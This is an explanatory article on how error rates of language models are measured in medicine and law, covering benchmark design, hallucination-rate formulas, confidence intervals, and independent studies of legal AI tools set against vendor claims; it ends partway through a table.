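# Measuring how reliable language models are in high-stakes domains: why benchmarks have been scarce and how error rates are obtained

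## What does it mean to measure the reliability of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about chest pain, eviction notices, polling places and retirement accounts. Medicine, law, elections and personal finance are high-stakes domains, meaning that a wrong answer can cause serious harm. To measure how reliable a model is in one of these domains, researchers ask it questions, judge the replies and count the bad ones.

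The usual way to measure a language model's reliability is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a stated way of scoring the answers. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter that uses law as its example, compares benchmarks to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs. In the simplest kind, each item pairs an input with a desired output. Engineers give the model the inputs, compare its outputs with the desired ones, and summarize the comparison in one number. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, that number is the share of labels that match. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) says that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. A company that tests its own product privately may well obtain an error rate, but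 outsiders can't compare it with the error rates of other products.

### Exam scores and error rates

The best-known results for language models in medicine are exam results. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* that models already reach expert-level scores on medical licensing exams, and their own test shows how such scores are produced. They gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions, with a prompt that described a closed-book medical exam and told the model to return only one letter. A script then read the letter, so grading took almost no effort and required no judgment.

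People with legal or medical problems ask questions without a list of answers to choose from. Guha and colleagues use the example "Can I be fired for telling my coworker my salary?" Two good answers might share almost no wording, so a script that matches text can't grade them and a person has to read them. A lawyer's answer would also state the relevant legal principle and apply it to the facts, whereas a multiple-choice test gives full credit for the right letter, and guessing among four options scores 25% on average. An open answer can also reach the right conclusion but get wrong a detail that matters more than the rest of the answer, such as a filing deadline.

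An exam score of 90% therefore does not mean that a model will answer one in ten of the public's questions wrongly. Scores on different exams also can't be compared directly. Luo and colleagues point out that 70% on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, reflects a different level of ability from 70% on MedXpertQA, a set aimed at experts.

Exam scores carry some information about open-ended work. The same study compared how models rank by exam accuracy with how they rank on other tests, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.46 for open-ended clinical questions, with 12 models in common, and −0.30 for summaries of clinical notes, with 14. The negative result could be chance with so few models, but it gives no sign that exam scores predict the quality of summaries. Someone choosing between two models could reasonably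 glance at their exam scores, but would need an error rate to know how often either will mislead a patient.

### Four choices behind an error rate

An error rate is the share of answers judged wrong or harmful, out of a stated total. It depends on four choices: which questions to ask, what counts as an error, who judges the answers, and what total to divide by. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is a convenient example because its developer, Artificial Analysis, has published all four. Artificial Analysis is a company that evaluates AI models independently of their makers.

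A model's measured error rate depends partly on the questions it is asked. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried them on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. The models answer from memory, with no web search. A year later, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes, which include dropping questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. Error rates from this test describe performance on hard factual questions and would be a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs on the questions people typically ask.

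Measuring reliability also requires defining an error. The test sorts answers into four classes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The prompt also states that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong, an instruction that ordinary users rarely give. Other researchers define errors differently. In studies of legal research tools, for example, an answer can count as a hallucination because the source it cites does not support it.

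AA-Omniscience uses another language model to grade answers. The team first chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human grading better than those of three alternatives, and version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Grading by a language model is workable when the correct answer is "24.8", but judging a page of medical advice may take a physician. Physicians disagree, so studies report statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance.

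### What the errors are divided by

The total looks like the dullest of the four choices, but it causes a good deal of confusion. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. A reader could easily conclude that 59% of the model's answers are false. The definition is:

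hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. Of the remaining questions, it is the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer or giving a partially correct answer.

To turn 59% into an ordinary error rate one also needs the model's accuracy. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a model with this rate gets 60% of all questions right. The other 40% are the questions it did not get right, and 59% of 40% is 23.6%. So it is wrong on 23.6% of all questions. If there are no partial answers, it answered 60% + 23.6% = 83.6% of the questions, and 23.6 out of 83.6 is about 28%. The same hallucination rate is compatible with very different error rates:

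| Accuracy (invented) | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | 35.4% | about 47% |
| 60% | 59% | 23.6% | about 28% |
| 75% | 59% | 14.8% | about 16% |

Published scores show the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the leaderboard for the current test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model must be wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it fails to answer correctly, which is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. That rate sounds alarming for the most accurate model on the list, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

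In results from 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, but the answers Haiku gave were no more reliable than GPT-5's. Haiku got 16% of the questions right, and GPT-5 got 39%. Leaving partial answers aside, Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Of the questions each model answered, Haiku got about 58% wrong and GPT-5 about 56%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer far more often.

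Other researchers use "hallucination rate" for a different fraction. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable responses 38.80% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67% because Llama declined to answer more often. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, the rates would be about 49% and 96%.

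The right total depends on who is using the rate. A patient who has just read an answer wants to know how often answers like it are wrong. A hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot also has to count the questions the chatbot turns away, since leaving questions unanswered has drawbacks too. Artificial Analysis' rate shows how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, which is useful to developers but gives little indication of how often that happens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which means OpenAI's newer model guessed much less when it did not know.

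### How far off a measured rate can be

Nobody can test a chatbot on every health question that people will ask it next year. Those questions are the target population, and a benchmark is at best a sample of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger pool, which makes it possible to estimate how much a score depends on which questions happened to be drawn.

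Suppose physicians judge 200 answers and find 34 of them wrong, an invented result. The measured error rate is 17%. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 200) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 22%. If many teams each drew their own 200 questions and computed an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. More questions help, but slowly, because of the square root. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, 800 in this case.

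Intervals also help readers avoid reading too much into a ranking. Say a second model gets 24 of the 200 answers wrong, or 12%, which is five points better than the first. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the interval for the difference is about seven points either way, so the two models could be equally good. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question when both have answered the same questions. If both models got the same 16 questions wrong, the interval shrinks to just under five points either way, which barely excludes zero. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results.

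The interval accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled. If the questions came from an exam book, or if the grader systematically missed a certain kind of mistake, the true error rate for real users could lie far outside it. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The choice makes little difference for 34 errors in 200 questions, where the Wilson interval runs from 12.4% to 22.8%.

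If a model gets 0 of 200 answers wrong, the standard formula gives an error rate of 0%, plus or minus 0, which wrongly implies that the model is perfect. A better method is to find the highest true error rate at which a result with no errors would not be surprising. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of n answers in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 200 answers with no errors, the upper limit is about 1.5%.

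Showing that a model errs less than once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake, or about 4,700 if there is one mistake. A model that errs once in every 100 answers on average has a 13% chance of a perfect score on a 200-question test. One error in 1,000 is not too strict a standard for a popular service, because it still means 1,000 wrong answers over a million medical questions.

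### Repeated runs of the same question

Asking 200 questions fifteen times each produces 3,000 answers, but it does not replace asking 3,000 different questions. The repeated answers will still differ, sometimes greatly, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, reports that two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two competing models.

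But the fifteen replies all concern the same question. If a model has the wrong dose for a certain drug, asking again mostly reproduces the mistake, and it brings no news about the thousands of drugs that are not on the test. Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

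Raising K shrinks the second part and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. In this example, no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Treating answers as independent when they aren't makes the interval far too narrow. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, ten runs of the 200-question test produce 2,000 answers and 340 errors, and the standard formula gives an error rate of 17% plus or minus 1.6 points. The correct margin is still 5.2 points, because the repeated runs add no new information. Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, draws its 9,622 questions from 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for that, the standard error was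 three times as large.

Repeats are useful for other purposes. When Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 in a test of long-document reading, the average interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The company wanted to know whether different hosting services degrade the same model, and a fixed set of questions is enough to test that. Repeats also distinguish a model that gets every question wrong a tenth of the time from one that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, even though their average error rates are the same. A careful user may catch the first model's mistakes by asking twice, but the second model will give the same wrong answers again.

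Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also makes scores steadier. Miller advises against lowering it for that reason alone, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. Researchers would then have a precise score for a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test of 1,000 medical answers contains 950 about routine matters and 50 about emergencies. The model gets 19 of the routine answers (2%) and 20 of the emergency answers (40%) wrong, so its overall error rate is 3.9%. That figure is accurate, but relying on it to decide whether the model should advise people with chest pain would be a serious mistake.

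These numbers are invented, but real models also perform unevenly. Luo and colleagues sorted their exam questions into 11 medical topics and found that overall accuracy hid striking differences between them. At launch, Artificial Analysis' knowledge test *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and xAI's Grok 4 first in health. Performance can also differ between groups of people. Guha and colleagues cite facial recognition, where benchmarks exposed large gaps between subgroups.

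An average also depends on the mix of questions, which the test's designers choose. Luo and colleagues took exactly 100 questions from each topic, which is sensible for comparing topics but doesn't reflect how often patients ask about each. In the invented test, the same model would have an error rate of 2.4% if emergencies made up 1% of the questions, and 9.6% if they made up 20%.

The obvious remedy is to report each subgroup's error rate separately, but small subgroups give imprecise estimates. If a model makes 20 errors in 50 emergency answers, the confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 26% to 54%, which is wide but high enough to cause concern. A small subgroup with no errors is harder to interpret, because a test with only ten emergency questions, all answered correctly, cannot rule out an error rate of 26%.

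## How do claims about reliability compare with measured error rates?

Legal research software is a good test of advertised reliability because its makers have published specific claims and independent researchers have tested some of the same products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market. Both launched AI research tools in late 2023, after lawyers had got into trouble for filing briefs with cases that ChatGPT had made up. The tools write answers to lawyers' questions, citing cases and statutes. A Thomson Reuters executive said hallucinations were nearly zero, but researchers at Stanford and Yale then measured rates of 17% to 33%.

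### What the companies promised

In October 2023, LexisNexis announced that Lexis+ AI would deliver "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The promise covers only the citations, not the rest of the answer. The announcement also equates hallucinations with "invented content", so a link to a real case is consistent with the promise even if the case is irrelevant to the question. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management at LexisNexis, strengthened the claim to "100% hallucination-free" but added that "our promise is not perfection" and that no such tool is fully accurate. The distinction between citations and answers is easy to miss, and the trade press missed it. The headline of LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) mentions hallucination-free answers.

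Thomson Reuters defined hallucinations more broadly. In its *Legal research meets generative AI*, an employee describes them as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", and the company claims to avoid them by relying on Westlaw's content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the main independent study of these tools, quotes a Thomson Reuters executive as saying in a February 2024 interview that the technology behind Westlaw's tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In the same interview, an executive seemed to use the word only for made-up cases, statutes and regulations. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters had bought for $650 million, claimed that its assistant "does not make up facts".

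These claims rest on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a database for documents that seem relevant and gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. For example, a RAG system can look up the year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided instead of relying on what the model learned in training. This should prevent many mistakes, but the search may return the wrong documents, and even when it returns the right ones, the model may misread them.

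Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case with a real citation, but the opinion was unpublished, almost never cited, and written by a different judge. The citation was still free of hallucination by LexisNexis' definition.

### How the independent test worked

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before testing. Registering questions first helps prevent researchers from seeing the answers and then keeping the questions that make a product look bad. The set had 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 questions about law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 requests for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 questions with a false premise. In one of the false-premise questions, the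 user asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 had to answer without looking up sources. The team graded every answer by hand for correctness and groundedness. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is grounded if it includes citations to law that supports its key statements, ungrounded if it includes no citations for them, and misgrounded if the cited source does not support them.

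Take the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that settled the matter, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. The study's definition is:

hallucinated = incorrect or misgrounded

Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete, and answers that are correct and grounded count as accurate. This definition is stricter than either company's. One false sentence in a long, otherwise excellent answer makes it a hallucination. The grading is lenient about gaps, though: an answer that leaves things out still counts as correct if everything it says is true.

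People can disagree about legal judgments of this sort. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and gave the same final label to 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa was 0.77, which the researchers call substantial agreement. Because the labels differed on about one answer in seven, a difference of a few points between tools is weak evidence that one is more reliable.

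### What the researchers found

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate over all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong or misgrounded.

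GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so retrieval seems to help. The comparison may somewhat overstate the legal tools' advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages a model with no database to guess. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

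A quick check would miss many of the errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. A lawyer who clicked the link would find a real decision about the right statute, and would have to read it to learn that the law was no longer in force. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

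Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors were the most common factor, at 61%. Westlaw's tool had often found useful documents and then misread them, so a better search engine alone would not have fixed the problem.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. If mistakes were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate among complete answers from 21% to about 31%. By that rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

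### How the companies replied

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Emily Colbert, the executive in charge, explained in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own practice guides and is designed to decline questions they don't cover. She recommended the Westlaw tool for this kind of test and was confident the results would be positive.

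She had a fair point about the 62% of answers that were incomplete. Her point explains the hallucinations less well, because a tool that lacks the right documents can decline to answer. In late May 2024, the researchers ran their questions on the product she recommended. The share of accurate answers roughly doubled, from about 20% to 42%, and the share of hallucinations also roughly doubled, from 17% to 33%.

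The two sides also disagree about when Thomson Reuters gave access. Colbert wrote that the company did so in the days before publication. According to Magesh and colleagues, it turned down three requests and gave access only after the first results were out.

After the Westlaw results appeared, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, published Thomson Reuters' internal accuracy figure of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". He wrote that the company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He suggested that the study had found more errors because it included "question types we very rarely or never see". He also pointed out that the product's homepage had always warned of occasional inaccuracies.

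LexisNexis treated the study as good news. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) stresses that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but does not give Lexis+ AI's own hallucination rate. The piece repeats that the company's promise covers only linked citations. It also quotes the original launch as offering "authority-backed" citations, but the 2023 press release used the term "hallucination-free".

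### Why one tool can have error rates of 10% and 33%

Dahn's figure is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero". Thomson Reuters (2024) reported in August that customers had asked AI-Assisted Research more than 1.5 million questions. If a tenth of the answers contained an inaccuracy, that is more than 150,000 answers. "Nearly zero" is still defensible if it refers only to made-up cases and statutes, but few buyers would have guessed that meaning.

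The larger puzzle is the gap between the company's error rate of 10% and the researchers' figure of 33%. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares the company's 90% accuracy figure with the researchers' 42%, which makes the gap look much larger. Some of that gap comes from incomplete answers, which the researchers did not count as accurate and Thomson Reuters may have treated differently. But counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise the researchers' accuracy figure only to 67%.

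Bad luck in the choice of questions can't explain the high error rate either. Westlaw's tool failed about 67 of 202 questions, a rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 40%. A tool with a true error rate of 10% on questions like these would be expected to fail about 20.

Claimed and measured error rates could differ, even if both are correct, because they are based on different mixes of questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool errs on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones. If a sixth of customers' questions are hard, its error rate for them is 10%. If 93% of the questions in a researchers' test are hard, the researchers will measure an error rate of about 33%.

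Dropping the study's most artificial questions, which are probably the 22 with false premises and the 30 about simple facts, would not bring the error rate of Westlaw's tool down to 10%. At that rate, the tool would have failed only 15 of the other 150 questions, so it would have had to fail all 52 of the dropped ones to reach its measured total. But Magesh and colleagues report that it often corrected false premises without hallucinating, and the tools as a group were most accurate on those questions.

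So the disagreement must extend to the ordinary-looking questions. Either the bar exam problems and conflicts between courts were much harder than what Westlaw's customers usually ask, or the company's graders accepted things that the researchers counted as errors, or both. A lawyer checking whether an answer is useful might well accept a weak citation that counts as an error under the study's definition.

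Outsiders can't determine what explains the discrepancy, because Thomson Reuters has not published its questions or its grades. Guha, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026) that differences in the questions may explain it, but that nobody can know without seeing how the company built its test. Repeating the measurement independently is also difficult. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, many of the products are open only to law firms, and LexisNexis' terms of service forbid automated queries, so researchers have to paste in each question by hand.

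Magesh and colleagues chose demanding questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as advertised, so they do not present 33% as the share of Westlaw answers that are wrong in daily use. The exact mix of questions matters little for that test, because the claim of "nearly zero" errors fails on a wide range of reasonable questions. Readers can check this, since the researchers released half of their questions with the tools' answers and the grades. As an estimate of the error rate customers experienced in 2024, 33% may well be too high, and there is no good way to tell whether an estimate of 10% would be too low.

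### A score of 94% on easier questions

Paxton AI, a start-up that sells a legal assistant, took a more open approach but still published a misleading number. In July 2024, it announced "94%+ accuracy" on what it called the Stanford Hallucination Benchmark, although the precise figure was 93.82%. LawNext's *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024) describes this as accuracy on legal research tasks.

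Most of the tasks were lookups, such as checking whether a case exists, which court heard it, or who wrote the majority opinion. Four of the researchers who tested Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had designed the tasks for an earlier study of public chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those chatbots had to answer from memory and hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average. The tasks are much easier for a product connected to a database of cases. Paxton did not run the benchmark's six most complex tasks, because they were not in the published data, and it left out three of the remaining tasks for technical reasons.

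The calculation also helps. Across 1,600 questions, Paxton's tool answered 83.3% correctly, hallucinated on 5.3% and abstained on 11.4%. The company worked out accuracy for each task as

accuracy = correct / (correct + hallucinated)

and averaged the results, so abstentions drop out. Its own glossary defines accuracy as the proportion of tasks answered correctly, which would be 83.3%. Abstaining is often the right thing for a legal tool to do, and 5.3% is a respectable result on these questions. It just can't be set against the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, because many of their questions called for legal analysis and a correct answer with a bad citation counted as a failure.

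Guha and colleagues criticize the same headline because even very simple programs score almost perfectly on the underlying task of recognizing when one case overrules another. That task seems to match a separate 94% claim, which Paxton made for its citator, a tool for checking whether a case is still good law. But the lookup questions were also too easy. To its credit, Paxton published the breakdown and the detailed results, so readers can see what the 94% leaves out, which they can't do for Thomson Reuters' 90%.

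### What has changed since 2024

All the figures from Magesh and colleagues describe software as it was in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool within weeks of the test, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with far stronger models. The old rates are therefore a poor guide to how these products perform today.

LexisNexis has also toned down its language. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), which appears to be a later version of Wellen's post, calls the citations "verified and reliable" and no longer uses the words "hallucination-free". LexisNexis (2025) advises users to trust only linked citations and to check each one before relying on it. Thomson Reuters has instead made stronger claims. *Retrieval-augmented generation in legal tech* (Ju), an article on the company's website, puts its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, "above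 95% accuracy on legal tasks". Without knowing the tasks, the grading rules and how refusals were treated, a buyer can learn little from either this figure or the 90% one.

### A test against lawyers

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a newer comparison, the *VLAIR* study of legal research. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. Large law firms contributed reference answers and the questions, which were meant to resemble everyday work in private practice. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

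The score is 50% accuracy, 40% quality of the cited sources, and 10% clarity and presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the specialist products. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which suggests that their legal databases help.

These are impressive results for the AI products, but the lawyers tended to write short, direct answers and lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer, so their 69% does not mean that they got 31% of the questions wrong. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations, the lawyers gave the basic rule and one court ruling but said little about the exceptions. They scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers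 had fewer zero scores overall than the products.

The lawyers did better than the AI products when a question depended on professional context. One such question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they treated it as a real estate question, missed the right provisions of California law, or both.

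Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. Together, those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, compared with 5 to 9 points in the headline scores. The margins can't come from the same averages as the headline scores, so they are best left out of any comparison.

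It is tempting to set ChatGPT's 80% beside Westlaw's 42% and conclude that the problem has largely gone away. Models certainly have improved, but the two studies do not measure the same thing. Vals AI gives each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors can still earn two. Suppose an answer reaches the right conclusion with one small error (two points out of three), includes a citation that does not support it (one out of three) and reads well (full marks). Its score is

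0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. Magesh and colleagues would count the same answer as a hallucination, with no partial credit.

Readers also can't calculate an error rate from the average accuracy score. A score of 80% could mean that 80% of the answers were perfect and 20% worthless, or that 40% were perfect and 60% earned two points out of three, in which case most answers had something wrong or missing. The questions differ too. Vals AI told the products which body of law to search, which removes a common source of error.

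The study also includes none of the products from the 2024 test, so it can't show whether they have improved. Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Some had signed up to have their research tools tested for Vals AI's first legal report, which came out in February 2025 and covered seven other tasks. When Vals AI moved legal research into a separate study, those vendors opted out. Vendors that expect poor scores have a reason to stay away, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

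## Why have benchmarks for high-stakes domains been scarce?

Law firms that want to check a vendor's reliability claims have had few public tests to use. In their 2024 handbook chapter, Guha and colleagues described benchmarks for law, finance and medicine as rare compared with those for older uses of AI, such as recognizing objects in photographs. By 2026, Guha and colleagues were calling law an outlier and describing medicine as a field with benchmarks for a wide range of tasks. The two accounts can be reconciled because medicine has a huge number of exam questions but far fewer tests that resemble the work of a clinic.

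### What medicine has and what it lacks

*OpenMedEval* tested 172 open-source models on about 326,000 medical questions from 93 datasets, so the questions themselves are plentiful. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, 23 of which appeared after 2023. It classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. The largest benchmark has 300,901 questions, but experts have reviewed few of them individually.

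In that review, leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure a single drop in accuracy.

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in the medical journal *JAMA*, shows that early research rarely used real patient data. It covers 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, while only 5%, or about 26 studies, used data from the care of real patients. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of the studies, and 1.2% examined whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right.

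A newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The earlier review found 5%, but the two used different methods to find and sort studies, so the increase is only a rough indication of progress. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were prospective randomized trials, which randomly assign people to use a model or not and then follow what happens.

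Many of these studies were also small. At least a quarter had samples of fewer than 30, and a model that makes no errors on 30 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

### The price of expert time

Benchmarks for high-stakes domains have been scarce partly because expert judgment is expensive. Judging whether a tenant has received sound advice takes a lawyer, and lawyers can charge clients more than $1,000 an hour. Almost anyone can judge whether a film review is positive, so that work can go to crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Guha and colleagues put their cost at $15 to $30 an hour.

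That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because $1,000 is a price for legal representation and researchers can often pay less, and much less in China. *LexPilot* (2026) describes hiring two experts with master's degrees in law at $15 an hour, the low end of the range for American crowdworkers. Each question in *PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, took experts an average of three hours, at an estimated cost of just over 100 yuan (about $14). But a Chinese law degree does not qualify someone to grade advice about an eviction in Ohio, so researchers building American legal benchmarks can't simply hire cheaper experts in China.

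CUAD, a dataset for testing whether software can find the important clauses in a contract, is the best-known example of how much such benchmarks can cost. It contains more than 13,000 annotations by legal experts from the Atticus Project, which relied on volunteers (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The law students among them trained for 70 to 100 hours first. The project estimated that the dataset, which covers about 500 contracts, would have cost more than $2 million without volunteers.

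The estimate assumes that reviewers read each of 9,283 pages at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour. That comes to 3,100 to 6,200 hours, or $1.5 million to $3.1 million. The total depends heavily on the hourly rate. At $200, the same work would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million, which would still be a lot of money for a university research group.

Most of CUAD's cost was a one-time expense, because once lawyers have marked the right passages, a script can check any number of models against them. Benchmarks with open-ended answers keep costing money, because someone has to read each new model's answers.

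Suppose a team wants to show that a chatbot gives seriously wrong legal answers less than once in 1,000 questions. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 answers without an error. Say three lawyers grade each answer, taking ten minutes each, at an assumed $200 an hour:

3,000 answers × 3 graders × 10 minutes = 90,000 minutes = 1,500 hours

1,500 hours × $200 = $300,000

This works out at $100 per answer, for one version of one model. By contrast, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report paying $60.60 for twelve models to answer 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions each. A script marked the nearly 37,000 answers. Given this difference in cost, it is unsurprising that researchers have favoured exam questions.

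Ten minutes is a guess, and the real time varies greatly with the length of the answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,000 judgments of legal work in 242 hours, or roughly five minutes each, excluding 56 records of more than half an hour. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts graded answers to detailed business questions. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and a grader took around five hours to assess six of them.

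| Time per grade | Basis | Hours for 9,000 grades | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
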